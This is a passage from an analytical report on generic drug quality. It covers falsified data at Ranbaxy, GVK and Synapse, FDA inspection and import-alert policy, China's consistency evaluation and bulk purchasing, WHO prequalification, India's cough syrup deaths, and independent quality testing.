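Fear of shortages mainly affected what regulators did after they found a problem. European countries could keep GVK-tested medicines on sale if patients had no good alternative, while the companies had 12 months to submit new data. EMA's *Synapse* explains that countries could postpone suspending Synapse-tested medicines for up to two years. These exceptions were reasonable, since going without a medicine may be worse than taking one with doubtful data. But they also mean a company faces less immediate punishment when its drug is hard to replace.

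Regulators often needed an insider to tell them where to look, and insiders took serious risks. After accusing Ranbaxy, Thakur feared for his family's safety and hired round-the-clock guards. GVK found its former employee's name in the properties of a PDF attached to the anonymous email and filed a police complaint. Thakur eventually received more than $48 million under American whistleblower law, but when he first contacted the FDA, he had no lawyer and didn't know such a reward existed. Synapse is the encouraging exception, because the strongest evidence came from comparing volunteers' results, which regulators can do without an insider.

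### Fraud or poor practice?

Some bad data come from carelessness. According to RAPS's *FDA Warns Sandoz, Dr. Reddy's Indian Sites*, the FDA criticised a Sandoz factory in India for giving contract workers training materials only in English, although many did not speak it. Workers who do not understand the rules will make mistakes even if they are honest.

Invented data are often too neat, whereas carelessness usually makes records incomplete or inconsistent. Kathy Spreen, a Ranbaxy executive in the United States, was at first impressed that the blood curves for a diabetes drug matched the brand's perfectly. When the same thing happened with an acne drug, she suspected that someone had made up the data. She asked colleagues in India for the underlying records, which they kept promising but never sent.

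Ranbaxy's falsification was clearly deliberate. Thakur's team heard that staff had forged a procedure document, backdated it, and left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old. GVK's falsification was systematic but less clearly deliberate, since the official letter also blamed poor training and a failure to understand why data integrity mattered. At Synapse, the Spanish inspectors found weak computer controls and said only that the laboratory could not rule out intentional misrepresentation.

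Carelessness and dishonesty are hard to separate because bad records also protect dishonest staff. If a factory routinely throws away raw data, an inspector can't tell whether a missing result was a failed test or a lost sheet of paper. Better training would reduce carelessness, but it might only teach a dishonest company to fake records more convincingly.

### Low costs or the race to be first?

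Saving money was clearly one motive. Ranbaxy's scientists said managers told them to use cheaper, lower-quality ingredients. In 1989 Dingell cited reports that Pharmaceutical Basics had substituted a cheaper raw material in an epilepsy drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Dingell Seeks Generic Epilepsy Drug Tests* reports that some patients then had seizures the drug should have prevented, and at least two died, though no direct evidence linked the deaths to the drug.

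In the United States, speed could be worth far more than lower production costs. The first company to challenge a brand's patent successfully got six months in which the FDA would approve no other generic competitor of the same kind. Eban reports that the company could charge up to 80% of the brand's price during that time, and that the price fell to about 5% of the brand's as others entered. Suppose a drug has brand sales of $1 billion a year. A first filer that takes half the market for six months at 80% of the price has sales of $200 million. If ten companies then share the market equally at 5% of the price, each has sales of $5 million a year, so the first filer would need another 40 years to match its sales from those six months.

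Ranbaxy's methods fit this incentive. It sometimes tested small laboratory batches, which were cheaper and easier to control, and described them as the large batches that the FDA required. This saved time and money. The bribes of the 1980s also bought faster approval rather than cheaper production. The GVK insider thought that a failed felodipine trial would have delayed the drug's entry to the American market.

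The race for American exclusivity does not explain all of the false data. Ranbaxy invented the most data in countries such as Brazil and Kenya, where it was not competing for that exclusivity. Thakur says a Ranbaxy official told him that the company took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest and discovery least likely, but the official disputes his account. Most likely, low costs and early approval both made cheating profitable, and companies dared to do it where checks were weak.

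### Brand-name companies cheat too

Brand-name companies have also falsified data and sold substandard drugs, even though they charge higher prices. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million, 50% more than Ranbaxy paid, over adulterated drugs from its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. A former quality manager had exposed the problems. In 2019 the FDA announced that AveXis, part of Novartis, had submitted manipulated data from animal tests for Zolgensma, a gene therapy priced at about $2.1 million. AveXis knew about the problem before the FDA approved the treatment but told the agency only afterwards. The FDA left Zolgensma on the market because it still had confidence in the human trials.

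Generics had more than their share of serious recalls at the time of the 1989 scandal. Commissioner Young counted 25 recalls in the most dangerous category between October 1985 and June 1989, and 16 of them involved generics, according to Pink Sheet. Generics then made up almost a third of American prescription drug production but 64% of these recalls. The difference is large, but it rests on only 25 recalls, and a recall can follow an honest mistake. False data is also hard to blame on price competition alone, since it turned up with Zolgensma, which was one of the most expensive drugs in the world.

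## Did inspections and penalties raise standards in generic drugs?

Inspections and penalties probably raised standards in generic drugs, but few researchers have measured by how much. Regulators can count the faults they found, the applications companies withdrew and the factories they barred. It is much harder to show that the medicines improved as a result.

### How often inspectors come

The FDA keeps a list of more than 4,000 factories that make drugs for the American market. It scores them for risk and inspects those with the highest scores. Each inspection receives one of three ratings. The worst, "official action indicated", means the faults are serious enough for the FDA to act against the company.

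The FDA inspects Indian factories far more often than it did when Ranbaxy was fabricating its data. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts factories and inspections by country. If the FDA had spread its fiscal year 2023 inspections evenly within each country, it would have visited each Indian factory every 2.8 years, each American factory every 4.5 years and each Chinese factory every 5.4 years. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports that the FDA inspected 34% of Indian sites and 28% of Chinese sites the following year.

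Frequent inspections seem to improve compliance. Cuddy, Ridley and Lu studied FDA drug inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that factories followed the rules less well the longer it had been since their last inspection, according to RAPS. The pandemic makes this finding more convincing because it delayed inspections for reasons unrelated to a factory's quality. Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* reports that foreign inspections were still 79% below their earlier rate at the end of 2022.

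During the pandemic, however, the FDA gave priority to urgent cases, including factories it already suspected of problems. GAO found that the share of inspections with the worst rating rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, while the number of such ratings did not rise. Some of the link between long gaps between inspections and bad results may therefore come from how the FDA chose factories.

### The first surprise visits in India

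The FDA used to give foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, which also gave them time to hide problems. Sweeney (2025), an FDA official, lists the reasons for giving notice in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*: investigators need visas, translators and safe travel, a wasted trip is expensive, and notice ensures that the right staff and records are available.

In 2013 Altaf Lal, the new head of the FDA's India office, proposed making every inspection in the country unannounced or short-notice. The pilot began in January 2014. FDA staff and the State Department, rather than the factories, arranged hotels and visa letters, and factories got at most one business day's notice.

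Chemjobber (2019) quotes Katherine Eban's account of an early visit. Two investigators had planned to visit a factory in northern India on a Monday, but went on the Sunday instead because they suspected that its managers knew they were coming. They expected a quiet laboratory but found dozens of workers backdating documents that would have been finished by Monday.

Eban reports that the share of inspections with the worst rating was almost 60% higher during the pilot than before it. But the FDA was also becoming more suspicious of Indian companies, and it may have sent its best investigators to the worst factories. The pilot had no comparable group of announced inspections, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from arriving unannounced.

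The FDA ended the pilot in August 2015. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), its reasons were that the pilot had no proper protocol or criteria for judging it, and that the agency wanted to analyse the results before going further. An extract from Eban's book in Newsweek (2019) nevertheless describes the pilot as successful and its end as inexplicable. The lack of a proper protocol and criteria was a real defect, but the FDA could have fixed it without going back to giving factories long notice of inspections. The agency did keep some of the pilot's methods, and stopped involving factories in its investigators' travel plans.

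### The second attempt

GAO later criticised the FDA because for years it had not systematically recorded which foreign inspections were unannounced, so it could not compare them with announced ones. The FDA added a field for this to its database in June 2020, after the pandemic had stopped most inspections. Investigators also relied on translators supplied by the factory they were inspecting. Congress set aside $3.5 million for new pilot programmes, but when GAO reported in January 2022, the FDA had still not decided how to evaluate them.

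The new pilot started in March 2022 and has a much better design. The FDA plans about 250 surprise visits and 250 announced ones in India and China, and will compare their costs and findings. Manufacturers can get up to 72 hours' notice of a surprise visit, compared with at least eight weeks for an announced one. The FDA sends two investigators on each surprise visit for safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to need only one.

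Progress has been slow. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 of the roughly 500 inspections. Sweeney put the pilot at about 61% complete in October 2025, and Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reports about 62% for March 2026.

In May 2025, without waiting for the results, the FDA announced that it would expand surprise visits to foreign factories generally. It said in its press release that inspectors find serious faults abroad more than twice as often as at home. That is a reason to inspect foreign factories carefully, but it does not show whether surprise inspections work better than announced ones.

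FDA (2026) has since published figures for its offices in the two countries, and Lachman Consultants (2026) quotes them. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Surprise visits | Announced visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 | about 74 |
| India, 2026 (part of the year) | 76 | 87% | about 66 | about 10 |
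| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 | about 156 |
| China, 2026 (part of the year) | 114 | 61% | about 70 | about 44 |

The number of surprise visits nearly doubled in China but barely changed in India, where surprise visits became a larger share of the total because the office made far fewer announced ones. The 2026 figures date from early August, almost two months before the end of the fiscal year, and RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that surprise drug inspections in the two countries increased over the full year. Even so, inspectors may be visiting Indian factories less predictably but also less often.

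The expansion also makes the pilot harder to finish. The pilot needs about 250 announced inspections for comparison, and the FDA had started only 32 by May 2024. If nearly every inspection in India is now unannounced, the agency will struggle to reach 250.

Some evidence suggests that Indian factories improved while inspections became less predictable. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026) reports that the share of Indian inspections with the worst rating fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025. The Indian industry's own figures, which cover slightly different years, show a steeper fall. Surprise visits should uncover more faults, so the falling share suggests that factories had fewer of them. But the worst factories may also have stopped selling to the United States, which would lower the share even if no factory improved.

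### Who does the inspecting

How well an inspection works depends on the person who carries it out. The best study of this concerns medical devices rather than drugs, though the FDA regulates both. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) followed factories over seven years to see whether poor inspection results predicted later recalls. Their sample included 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls (DOTmed, *New study reveals medical device recall rates*, 2017).

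Inspection results predicted recalls, so inspectors were noticing things that matter. But the results became less reliable as the same investigator kept returning to the same factory. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. A factory with a 10% chance of a recall in some short period after the first visit would have roughly a 12% chance after the second and a 16% chance after the third.

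Investigators who return to the same factory may become less alert or keep checking what they checked last time. Ball and colleagues estimate that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, a fall of 20%. This assumes that the repeat visits caused the extra recalls. The FDA may instead have sent the same investigators back to factories with lasting problems, although repeat visits were linked to more recalls whatever rating the investigator gave.

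Inspectors also differ in how often they find faults. A House committee examined FDA inspections in India and China and, according to Pharma Manufacturing, found "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes". *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* reports that some inspectors consistently found faults while others found none. Some of this variation could be justified if the FDA sends experienced inspectors to the most suspicious factories. But a factory that expects a lenient inspector has less reason to fear a surprise inspection.

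### Making the industry pay

Since 2012, generic drug makers have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews and inspections. The fees started at about $300 million a year. According to a 2014 *New York Times* report, republished by The Made in America Movement as *Medicines Made in India Set Off Safety Worries*, the immediate result was that the FDA inspected 160 Indian factories in a year, three times as many as in 2009. An inspector general's report, summarised by RAPS, found that inspections of generic makers before approval rose by 60% between 2011 and 2013.

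Unlike the outside laboratories that test generics, FDA investigators can't lose a company's business, because the company can't choose its investigator or withhold the fee. By October 2025, these fees paid for 87 of the 210 investigators in the FDA's drug inspectorate, which covers human and animal drugs.

Money did not solve the staffing problem, though. Foreign drug inspections fell from 1,035 in fiscal year 2016 to 935 in 2018, before the pandemic. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main pool and lost 105, and the departures left it with many inexperienced staff. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. GAO blames constant travel, heavy workloads, low pay and poor training. Eglovitch reports that the FDA planned to add about 45 investigators but could not manage routine visits every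 two years.

The fees clearly paid for more inspections, but the case that they improved drugs depends on evidence that inspections improve drugs. GAO made a similar complaint in its 2016 report *Drug Safety*, which said the FDA had never assessed what its foreign offices contributed to drug safety.

### Keeping drugs out of the country

An import alert lets American border officials detain a factory's products without testing them. The alert applies until the factory convinces the FDA that it has fixed its faults, which usually takes another inspection. RAPS reports that the FDA used an import alert to bar ingredients from Polydrug Laboratories, an Indian company that Canadian and European inspectors had already warned.

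Import alerts immediately keep suspect drugs away from patients, and they put great pressure on companies that depend on American sales, but they are less reliable at reforming those companies. The FDA barred products from two Ranbaxy factories in 2008, a third in 2013 and a fourth in 2014. At the time of the third ban, Silverman (2013), in *Can FDA get tough?*, doubted that Indian drug makers had understood how serious the FDA was. Recovery can also be slow. The third factory, in Mohali, remained under import alert until 2017, three and a half years after its ban, and by then it had a new owner.

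The FDA often makes exceptions when patients have few alternatives. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans since 2013. For example, when it barred a large Sun Pharma factory at Halol in 2022, it let 14 products through on certain conditions. Losing a supplier can be worse for patients. After inspectors found serious problems at an Intas factory that supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a cancer drug, the factory stopped production and hospitals ran short. FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026) describes the regulation of generics as a balance between reducing risk and ensuring access.

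The FDA's exemptions, like Europe's for drugs tested by GVK and Synapse, weaken the penalty for companies whose drugs are hard to replace.

### Banning people and companies

Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act in 1992, after the bribery scandal of the 1980s. If someone is convicted of a federal felony connected with a drug's development or approval, the FDA must permanently ban them from working for any company that has or is seeking drug approvals. It can ban people for up to five years for lesser offences. A company convicted over a generic drug application can lose the right to submit new ones for one to ten years. Every applicant must also certify that it did not use a banned person's services.

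Banning individuals is attractive because a scientist who helps to falsify data risks a whole career, while a company can pay a fine out of its profits. The FDA has used the act mostly against individuals.

The effect of the bans is hard to isolate because the FDA tightened its pre-approval checks at about the same time. The bans did not deter everyone. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic maker in New Jersey, recalled all its drugs after its staff were found to have falsified test results. Bans are also harder to enforce against managers abroad whom American prosecutors can't easily bring to trial.

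### Paying insiders

American law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. The share is usually 15% to 25% if the government joins the case, and up to 30% if it doesn't. Cheryl Eckard, who exposed problems at GlaxoSmithKline's factory in Puerto Rico, received about $96 million, roughly twice what Thakur received for exposing Ranbaxy.

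The best evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which compares frauds at large American companies across industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government buys a lot of health care, so employees there are more likely to qualify for a reward. However, health care differs from other industries in many other ways, and the study covers corporate fraud in general, not just false drug data.

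Whistleblower rewards help regulators find fraud hidden behind perfect-looking paperwork, the kind inspectors are worst at detecting. But the rewards come late, as Thakur's did, and they cannot motivate a laboratory worker in Hyderabad who has never heard of them.

### China asks companies to check themselves

On 22 July 2015 China's drug regulator, then called the CFDA, listed 1,622 pending drug applications and told the applicants to check their own clinical trial data by 25 August. A company that found problems could withdraw its application without punishment. If a company didn't withdraw and inspectors found fabrication, it faced rejection, public naming and a temporary ban on new applications.

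Most companies withdrew. News reports in 2016 turned the result into a claim that 80% of Chinese trial data was fabricated, but the regulator's own numbers do not support it. By June 2017 the regulator had extended the check to 2,033 applications, and its progress report gave these totals:

| What happened | Applications |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew | 1,316 |
| No check needed, for example because the drug was exempt from trials | 258 |
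| Inspectors completed a visit | 313 |
| Inspectors suspected fabrication (included in the 313) | 38 |

Companies therefore withdrew 65% of all the applications, or 74% of the 1,775 that needed a check. Inspectors suspected fabrication in 12% of the applications they examined.

An honest company could have reasons to withdraw its application. Some trials were years old, and the hospitals that ran them had lost the records or never kept them to the standard the regulator now demanded. Suppose a company that withdrew would pay 5 million yuan to repeat a trial, while a company that didn't would lose 20 million if inspectors rejected its data and banned it from applying. Withdrawing would be cheaper if the chance of rejection were above 25%, and many honest companies with messy files would think their chance was that high.

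But the 12% figure probably understates the amount of fraud, because companies that knew their data was false had the strongest reason to withdraw before anyone checked. From these figures alone, the fraudulent share of the 1,775 applications could be anywhere from about 2%, counting only the 38 suspected cases, to 76%, counting every withdrawn application as well.

The check was efficient because companies withdrew over a thousand doubtful applications themselves, and inspectors had to visit only those that remained. It put the burden of proof on the company, whereas the FDA spent years trying to prove its case against Ranbaxy. But it also let dishonest companies withdraw without punishment and apply again later. And it covered only drugs awaiting approval, so the many generics already on sale in China needed a separate retesting programme.

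### India's rules and the poisoned cough syrup

Schedule M of India's drug regulations has set detailed manufacturing rules for decades. State governments, whose standards vary, license and inspect most factories. In 2014 G. N. Singh, then India's top drug regulator, said that if inspectors applied American standards to factories supplying Indian patients, "we will have to shut almost all of those," according to Deccan Herald.

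Attempts to inspect more strictly met resistance. After an Indian state regulator carried out surprise inspections, an industry delegation planned to take the matter to the state's chief minister (BioSpace, 2014).

In 2022 at least 66 children died in the Gambia, and the World Health Organization linked the deaths to Indian-made cough syrups containing diethylene glycol and a related poison. The manufacturer denied responsibility. Dozens of children died in Uzbekistan after taking syrup from another Indian company. Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent that can contaminate or replace the more expensive liquids used in syrups. A routine laboratory test can detect it.

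India responded by requiring exporters, from June 2023, to have cough syrup tested at an approved laboratory before shipping it. The government also revised Schedule M, adding stricter requirements for quality systems and risk management. Large companies had to comply by mid-2024, but small ones could get an extension to the end of 2025.

In September and October 2025, more than 20 children died in India itself, most of them in Madhya Pradesh, after taking a syrup called Coldrif. Its maker, Sresan Pharmaceutical, was a small company in Tamil Nadu. Government chemists found that the syrup was 48.6% diethylene glycol; the accepted limit is 0.1%. State inspectors then found more than 300 violations at the factory.

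The extension for small companies does not explain these deaths, because the old rules already required manufacturers to test their ingredients. A factory with hundreds of violations would probably have failed any serious inspection, surprise or not. The export test didn't cover the syrup, because Sresan sold it in India. India's experience is strong evidence that good rules achieve little when nobody checks whether factories follow them. It is weaker evidence about the effects of price competition, because many low-cost Indian factories that foreign regulators inspect regularly have much better records.

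### Which tools have the best evidence

The table ranks the tools by how good the evidence is that they raise standards, starting with the best.

| Tool | What people have measured | What remains only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Regular inspections | Drug factories follow the rules less well after long gaps | That the gaps cause all of the decline |
| Rotating investigators | Device recalls become more likely when the same investigator returns | That rotation would work as well for drugs |
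| China's self-check with penalties | Companies withdrew 1,316 applications | That later trials were more honest |
| Surprise visits | The worst ratings rose by almost 60% in India's first pilot | That surprise caused the rise, and that drugs improved |
| Whistleblower rewards | Employees expose a larger share of frauds in health care | That the fear of exposure prevents false data |
| Industry fees | The FDA made more inspections | That the extra inspections improved drugs |
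| Import alerts | The FDA kept suspect products out, with many exemptions | That other factories improved to avoid the same fate |
| Bans on people and companies | The FDA removed some offenders from the industry | That the threat deters others |

Only the first two rows have evidence about what happened in factories after a tool was used, and in both cases it is correlational. Surprise visits could move to the top if the FDA completes its pilot, because they are the only tool here with a planned comparison group. Bans rank last because hardly anyone has studied their effect, and they may well deter more fraud than their rank suggests.

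## Did retesting, purchasing rules and quality ratings raise standards in generic drugs?

Purchasing rules probably got patients better drugs where a large buyer refused to pay for products that had not passed an independent check. Quality ratings have achieved much less so far, because American buyers still can't see most of them and few have a reason to act on them. Both tools are meant to reward careful manufacturers, which inspections don't do.

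### How China retested its old generics

Before 2004, local Chinese authorities could license a drug for sale in their own region. *Improving access to medicines and beyond* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that some drugs of unreliable quality stayed on the market when the government merged these licences into national ones. Shanghai's regulator found that 3% of domestic generics were substandard, compared with less than 0.1% of imported ones, according to *A Case Study of Pharmaceutical Pricing in China*.

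In March 2016 the government ordered makers to prove that generics already on sale matched the originals. In this "consistency evaluation", the maker compares its product with the original in the laboratory and then runs a bioequivalence trial in people, with the same limits of 80% and 125% as the FDA. The government started with tablets and other solid oral medicines and left injections for later. *The Impact of the Consistency Evaluation Policy of Generic Drugs* gives the end of 2018 as the deadline for the first batch, which covered older drugs on the national list of essential medicines.

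In November 2018 China gave makers a much stronger reason to pass the evaluation. It began buying drugs for public hospitals in bulk, at first in 11 cities. Only original drugs and generics that had passed the evaluation could bid, and winning companies got a guaranteed volume of orders. By the end of 2025 the government had completed 11 rounds covering 491 products, with average price cuts of more than 50%.

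Buyers therefore use quality only to decide which makers may bid, and then choose among them on price. A maker that far exceeds the standard has no advantage in the bidding over one that barely passes.

### Whether the contracts made companies retest

*Dynamic effects of China's national volume-based procurement on generic drug consistency evaluation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted how many products passed the evaluation each month between 2013 and April 2024. The 2016 order had no statistically significant effect. After bulk purchasing began, the monthly number started rising by about 2.9 products every month, so about 35 more products were passing each month a year later.

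The timing makes it hard to attribute all of the later rise to purchasing. The first deadline under the 2016 order fell only a month after the first bulk purchase, and trials take time, so some of the rise may be a delayed response to the order. From July 2020, new generics also had to meet the standard to be approved, and the count includes them.

The timing of certifications within the purchasing rounds is more convincing evidence. In most rounds, the number of newly certified versions of the listed drugs peaked before or when the government published the list, then fell, while certifications of other drugs kept rising. Makers seem to have hurried to qualify for a contract and lost interest once they had missed the chance. Officials may also have chosen drugs that many makers had already certified, which would explain the peak but not the fall.

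By April 2024, makers had certified 8,920 products. Drugs in the purchasing scheme had an average of 17 certified versions, compared with about three for other drugs. But a certificate doesn't show whether the factory still makes the product as well as it did when the product passed the test.

China had nearly 8,000 drug companies in 2022, and many of their approvals were for drugs they didn't make. Ge and colleagues worry that small companies that lose a bid will stop production because they can't match the winners' prices. The few companies left could then control the supply of some drugs. This would be a serious drawback of the policy, but Ge and colleagues did not measure how many companies had stopped production, or whether those companies made worse drugs than the winners.

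### The doctors' complaints

In the bidding round of December 2024, winning bids for aspirin tablets were as low as 0.03 yuan each, less than half an American cent, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The following month, Shanghai hospital department head Zheng Minhua gave an interview that spread widely online. BBC's *'Ineffective' generic drugs fuel rare public anger in China* quotes Zheng's complaint about "anaesthetised patients who won't sleep". Zheng also described allergic reactions to antibiotics and said some laxatives and blood pressure drugs had failed to work.

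Twenty members of a political advisory body in Shanghai, most of them from the medical sector, made similar points in a proposal to the authorities. They said very low prices were leading unethical companies to cut corners, according to AusDoc's *Generic drugs in hospitals not fit for purpose, Chinese doctors warn*.

The National Healthcare Security Administration, which organises the purchasing, promised to disqualify any maker whose drugs had quality problems. It investigated by talking to experts and the heads of seven hospitals. The Standard reports that it concluded the complaints about anaesthetics and laxatives came from "subjective feelings". According to Caixin Global (2025), the inquiry began on 21 January, its findings came on 9 February, and officials found adverse reactions within expected limits.

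Neither side had good evidence. Doctors notice the patients for whom a drug fails, and they may blame a new, cheap generic when the original would also have failed. But interviews completed in less than three weeks could not have settled the question, and the agency was investigating its own programme.

### What studies of the winning drugs found

*Clinical efficacy and safety of medicines procured through China's national volume-based procurement* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 81 studies. The generics showed no significant difference from the original drugs in 60 of 62 comparisons of effectiveness and 55 of 65 comparisons of safety. Of the other ten safety comparisons, four favoured the original, three favoured the generic, and three had no clear direction. The table gives the six clear differences for which the review reports the number of patients affected.

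| Drug and side effect | Patients affected, winning generic | Patients affected, original |
|---|---|---|
| Moxifloxacin tablets: any adverse reaction | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| Olanzapine: abnormal blood glucose | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| Ceftriaxone in children: any adverse reaction | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Linezolid tablets: liver injury | 0% | 8.6% |
| Ceftriaxone: fall in a type of white blood cell | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Bortezomib: fatigue | 13.5% | 27.0% |

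We would expect chance and badly matched patients to produce differences in both directions, so they don't suggest that the winning generics are generally worse. The moxifloxacin result deserves a closer look, though, because it comes from more than 2,000 patients and the difference is large.

Most of the studies were too small to be very reassuring. Among those for which Zhang and Zhang could calculate detection limits, the typical study could reliably detect a fall in the share of patients who responded to treatment only if it was at least 16.5 percentage points. If the original worked for 90% of patients, such a study could easily have missed that a generic worked for only 75%. For safety, the typical study could reliably detect a higher risk only if it was at least 2.67 times as high as with the original.

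In 21 studies, recruitment began more than a year before the drug entered the scheme or overlapped with it by less than three months. Some patients counted as taking the winning product were therefore treated before it won, when its maker was not yet under pressure from the contract price. Zhang and Zhang also could not reproduce some of the statistics in six of the 24 studies they rechecked. They rate the certainty of the clinical evidence as very low.

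Official checks found few bad products. Of more than 1,600 winning products in the first nine rounds, officials removed nine (about 0.6%) for quality risks, and three of those nine were originals. The removal rate depends on how many products officials tested and how thoroughly.

China's scheme has probably removed many untested drugs from public hospitals, which raises the standard for entry. It is still unknown whether the quality of the winning drugs later fell along with their prices. This matters more in China than in countries where patients can ask for the brand-name drug, because Chinese public hospitals may not stock it.

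### Donors that buy from an approved list

Since 2001, the WHO has run a different kind of purchasing check, called prequalification. A maker submits data on a drug, and inspectors visit the factory and any outside laboratory that tested it. United Nations agencies use the resulting list to choose what to buy. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, bases its lists of approved products on it, according to *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?*. A maker that passes can compete for large international orders, and some countries register its drugs more easily.

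The donors' rule partly replaces national regulators that cannot adequately enforce drug quality. *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO’s prequalification programme* cites a 2018 finding that only 50 of the WHO's 194 member states could do so.

Prequalified products do much better in tests. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified samples (3.6%) failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 other samples (60.4%). It also cites a later finding that prequalified malaria drugs containing artemisinin had one-tenth the odds of being poor quality compared with those that weren't prequalified. If 20% of the other drugs were poor quality, about 2.4% of the prequalified ones would be.

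*Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines* reports that none of the 28 prequalified samples in southern Malawi failed. This is limited evidence, because even if 10% of such products were bad, 28 samples would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

These surveys compare different makers, so they cannot show how much any maker improved in order to pass. Companies that were already careful were the most likely to get on the list. But a donor that wants good medicine doesn't need to know whether the programme improved bad factories or merely identified good ones, because the gap between 3.6% and 60.4% matters to its patients in both cases.

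The programme doesn't help people who get their medicine from other sources. *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases* reports that only one of 506 samples of antibiotics and chronic-disease drugs collected in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was prequalified. The programme covered three of the 13 types of medicine in the study. Donor-funded orders gave manufacturers a reason to seek prequalification for their malaria and AIDS drugs, but nobody offered comparable orders for most of the others.

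### Pharmacy chains in India

A private company can also raise standards if customers learn to trust its name. Most Indian pharmacies are small independent shops, which often lack air conditioning even though heat damages medicines. *The secret weapon in the fight against counterfeit drugs* (Bennett and Yin, 2014) describes how a chain can buy in bulk from makers it trusts, run its own distribution and advertise its quality. These investments are too expensive for one shop but worthwhile for a company with hundreds.

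In *The Market for High-Quality Medicine*, Bennett and Yin (2019) worked with MedPlus, a pharmacy chain in southern India, to study how a chain store's entry into a local market in Hyderabad affected the shops already there. Drug quality at those shops rose by 5% and prices fell by 2%. Quality rose for both poorer and richer customers.

UCLA Anderson Review reports that the existing shops had bought from many wholesalers but now bought from fewer, which suggests that they chose suppliers more carefully. The improvement was larger for brands with only local distribution.

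The effect is modest, and it concerns which drugs and suppliers shops choose, rather than how factories make the drugs. Still, it is evidence that better quality need not mean higher prices. Independent shops could already find better drugs, and competition from a trusted chain gave them a reason to look. Unlike makers of apparently identical pills, the shops were competing for customers who could tell the chain from the others.

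### Scoring American factories

American hospitals can see whether a drug is FDA-approved, but they have little official information about which approved version is best. The FDA's quality management maturity programme is meant to change this by scoring how well a factory manages quality beyond the legal minimum, in areas such as management's commitment, technical skill and planning for disruptions.

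Three assessors spend five days on each factory and give marks from 1 to 5. For example, a factory that ignores risk in its decisions gets a 1 for risk management, and one that has perfected its approach at every stage of a drug's life gets a 5. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) gives the results for the nine factories in the first trial. Averaged across the five areas, the best scored 4.6 and the worst 2.4, although all had volunteered.

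But Twum identifies the factories only by letters, so no hospital can use the scores to choose a supplier. The programme is still a prototype, and in February 2026 the FDA invited up to nine factories to join a third trial, according to its *CDER Quality Management Maturity*. At nine a year, assessing every factory on the FDA's list would take more than 400 years. The scores measure management, and nobody has yet shown that factories with higher scores make better pills. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reports that the industry doubted the programme's direction and thought better ways of predicting quality were emerging.

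### Testing the pills themselves

Valisure's project with the US military rates products rather than factories. The military agreed to the project in 2023 without paying Valisure for the work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tainted Medicine Fears Spur Pentagon to Seek Outside Testing* (2023). By a 2026 military research conference, the project had covered 21 of 42 essential drugs, up from 13 in the earlier published results. *Independent Testing of DoW Essential Medicines* (Light, 2026) reports 851 production lots from 320 suppliers. Many products were still rated red, but buyers could find a green-rated product for most drugs.

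The best argument for such testing is the case of the transplant drug tacrolimus. The FDA received complaints about one generic version in 2012, and in 2023 the agency's clinical trials showed that it was not equivalent to the original. Valisure's laboratory test of how the drug dissolves took weeks and agreed with those trials. However, Light runs Valisure, owns shares in it and chose to present this comparison, so this single success deserves limited weight.

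The military has not yet turned these ratings into a purchasing rule. Light proposes that the government choose the "best value" drug instead of the cheapest acceptable one. Global Key Solutions' *Drug Quality in the Military Health System* (2026) describes interviews with 27 people in government, universities and industry about whether they would accept and use a quality score. Such interviews can reveal practical obstacles, but people may say they value quality and still buy the cheapest version.

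Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, has done more than most private buyers to check drug quality. It started extra checks with Valisure around 2021, and Citeline's *Valisure Aims To Show DOD, Others Which Generics Are Best* reports that it was trying out a requirement that suppliers be certified by Valisure. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the FDA has objected to independent testing, arguing that some laboratories are not trustworthy.

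In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would buy more drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers, test them and post the results on its website. It did not say how many drugs it would test or how often (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). If the results name the makers and cover enough products, hospitals will have official ratings they can use. The generic makers' trade association, AAM (2026), maintains that its members supply safe and effective medicines and complains of "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations" about their quality.

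### Saying where a drug was made

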